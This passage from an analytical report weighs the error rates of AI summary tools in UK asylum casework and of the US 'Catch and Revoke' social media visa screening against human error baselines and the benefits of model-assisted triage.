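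Later checks found more failures. The Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that specialists sampled 203 summaries between April and July 2026. At the first stage 22% failed, and at the second 30 of 56 failed, which Open Rights Group counts as 15% of the whole sample. It is unclear what counted as a failure or how the two stages were related, so the higher failure rate may not mean the tool has become worse since the trial.

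Open Rights Group also objects that the specialists checked only about 0.3% of the summaries. If the specialists chose these at random, 203 summaries are enough for a rough estimate, and a result of 15% would mean a true rate of about 10% to 20%. The bigger problem is that after the rollout it was up to caseworkers to stop the bad summaries among the rest, whereas in the trial a specialist stopped every one they noticed.

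The Home Office says that trained caseworkers make every decision and use the tools only to navigate interview records and policy information. It has promised to publish updated evaluations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). If caseworkers still read the whole transcript, an error in the summary may do little damage. If they use the summary to choose which pages to read, an omission could lead to a wrongful refusal. The time saved doesn't show which they do, and automation bias makes relying on the summary more dangerous.

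### Students' social media accounts

The US State Department began "Catch and Revoke", an AI-assisted search for Hamas supporters among student visa holders, on March 6, 2025. Later that month, it told consular officers to review the social media of all student visa applicants for links to terrorism. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Unions challenge alleged government surveillance program targeting noncitizens* gives these dates and also covers a lawsuit against the monitoring.

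Nobody seems to have published an error rate for this screening, and it is unclear whether AI has caused any particular wrong revocation, but critics have raised plausible concerns. JD Supra's *‘Catch and Revoke’ Program Takes Off* reports critics' argument that the system may rely on basic keyword searches. If so, it could flag a student who quoted Hamas to condemn it. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reports that free speech advocates and pro-Palestinian groups consider AI unsuitable for judging posts about such a complicated conflict.

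The digital rights group EFF objects that the programme punishes lawful speech, an objection that would apply even if the AI matched every account to the right student and understood every post. The State Department told the Washington Examiner that people who support foreign terrorist organisations threaten national security. That statement defends the programme's purpose but doesn't address its accuracy.

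Accuracy would be hard to measure here even with full access to the system, because two people can read the same post and disagree about whether it supports a terrorist group. A fair test would need several people to judge the same posts independently, and would count errors in identifying a student's account separately from errors in reading the posts. Counting successful appeals wouldn't be enough, because some students leave the country without appealing. According to JD Supra's sources, students described online notices that cancelled their visas and advised them to "self-deport" using a mobile app.

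### What happens without the tools

The strongest case for using models is that much public material would otherwise go unread. Suppose people publish 10,000 posts about the Dorvik strike in three languages, and 20 of them are useful. An analyst who has time for 500 posts, chosen at random, can expect to find one useful post, which may be in a language they can't read. If a model roughly translates all the posts and puts 14 of the 20 in its top 500, the analyst gets 14 times as many useful posts. About 97% of the selected posts are useless, but the useful share, 2.8%, is still above the 2% threshold for reading.

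People also make many errors without AI. The Home Office's checkers sampled 3,040 asylum decisions in the year to October 2025. According to Tuckett, they rated 54% as satisfactory, 40% as unsatisfactory but with the correct outcome, and 6% as unsatisfactory with the wrong outcome. In a separate check of 47 decisions to grant asylum, 37 didn't contain enough evidence to justify the outcome.

These figures aren't directly comparable with the 9% of summaries that failed in the trial, since a caseworker can reach the right decision despite a bad summary. They also don't describe work done entirely without AI, because the policy search tool had reached every unit by July 2025, and 38 of the 252 caseworkers who answered the inspectors' survey had used AI tools other than the two official ones.

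Inspectors also found that some caseworkers had used Copilot and ChatGPT improperly in interviews and decision letters. As in the West Midlands, staff had used AI without permission. An approved tool that saves each question and answer would at least let a supervisor find out where an error came from.

Faster summaries could improve decisions if caseworkers spent the time saved on the evidence. More than half of asylum interviews were already overrunning their two-hour slots, and inspectors found that some caseworkers had asked applicants to keep their answers short. But 84% of the caseworkers surveyed said that senior managers cared most about the number of cases they completed. Caseworkers may therefore use the 23 minutes saved on each transcript to decide more cases rather than to spend longer on each one.
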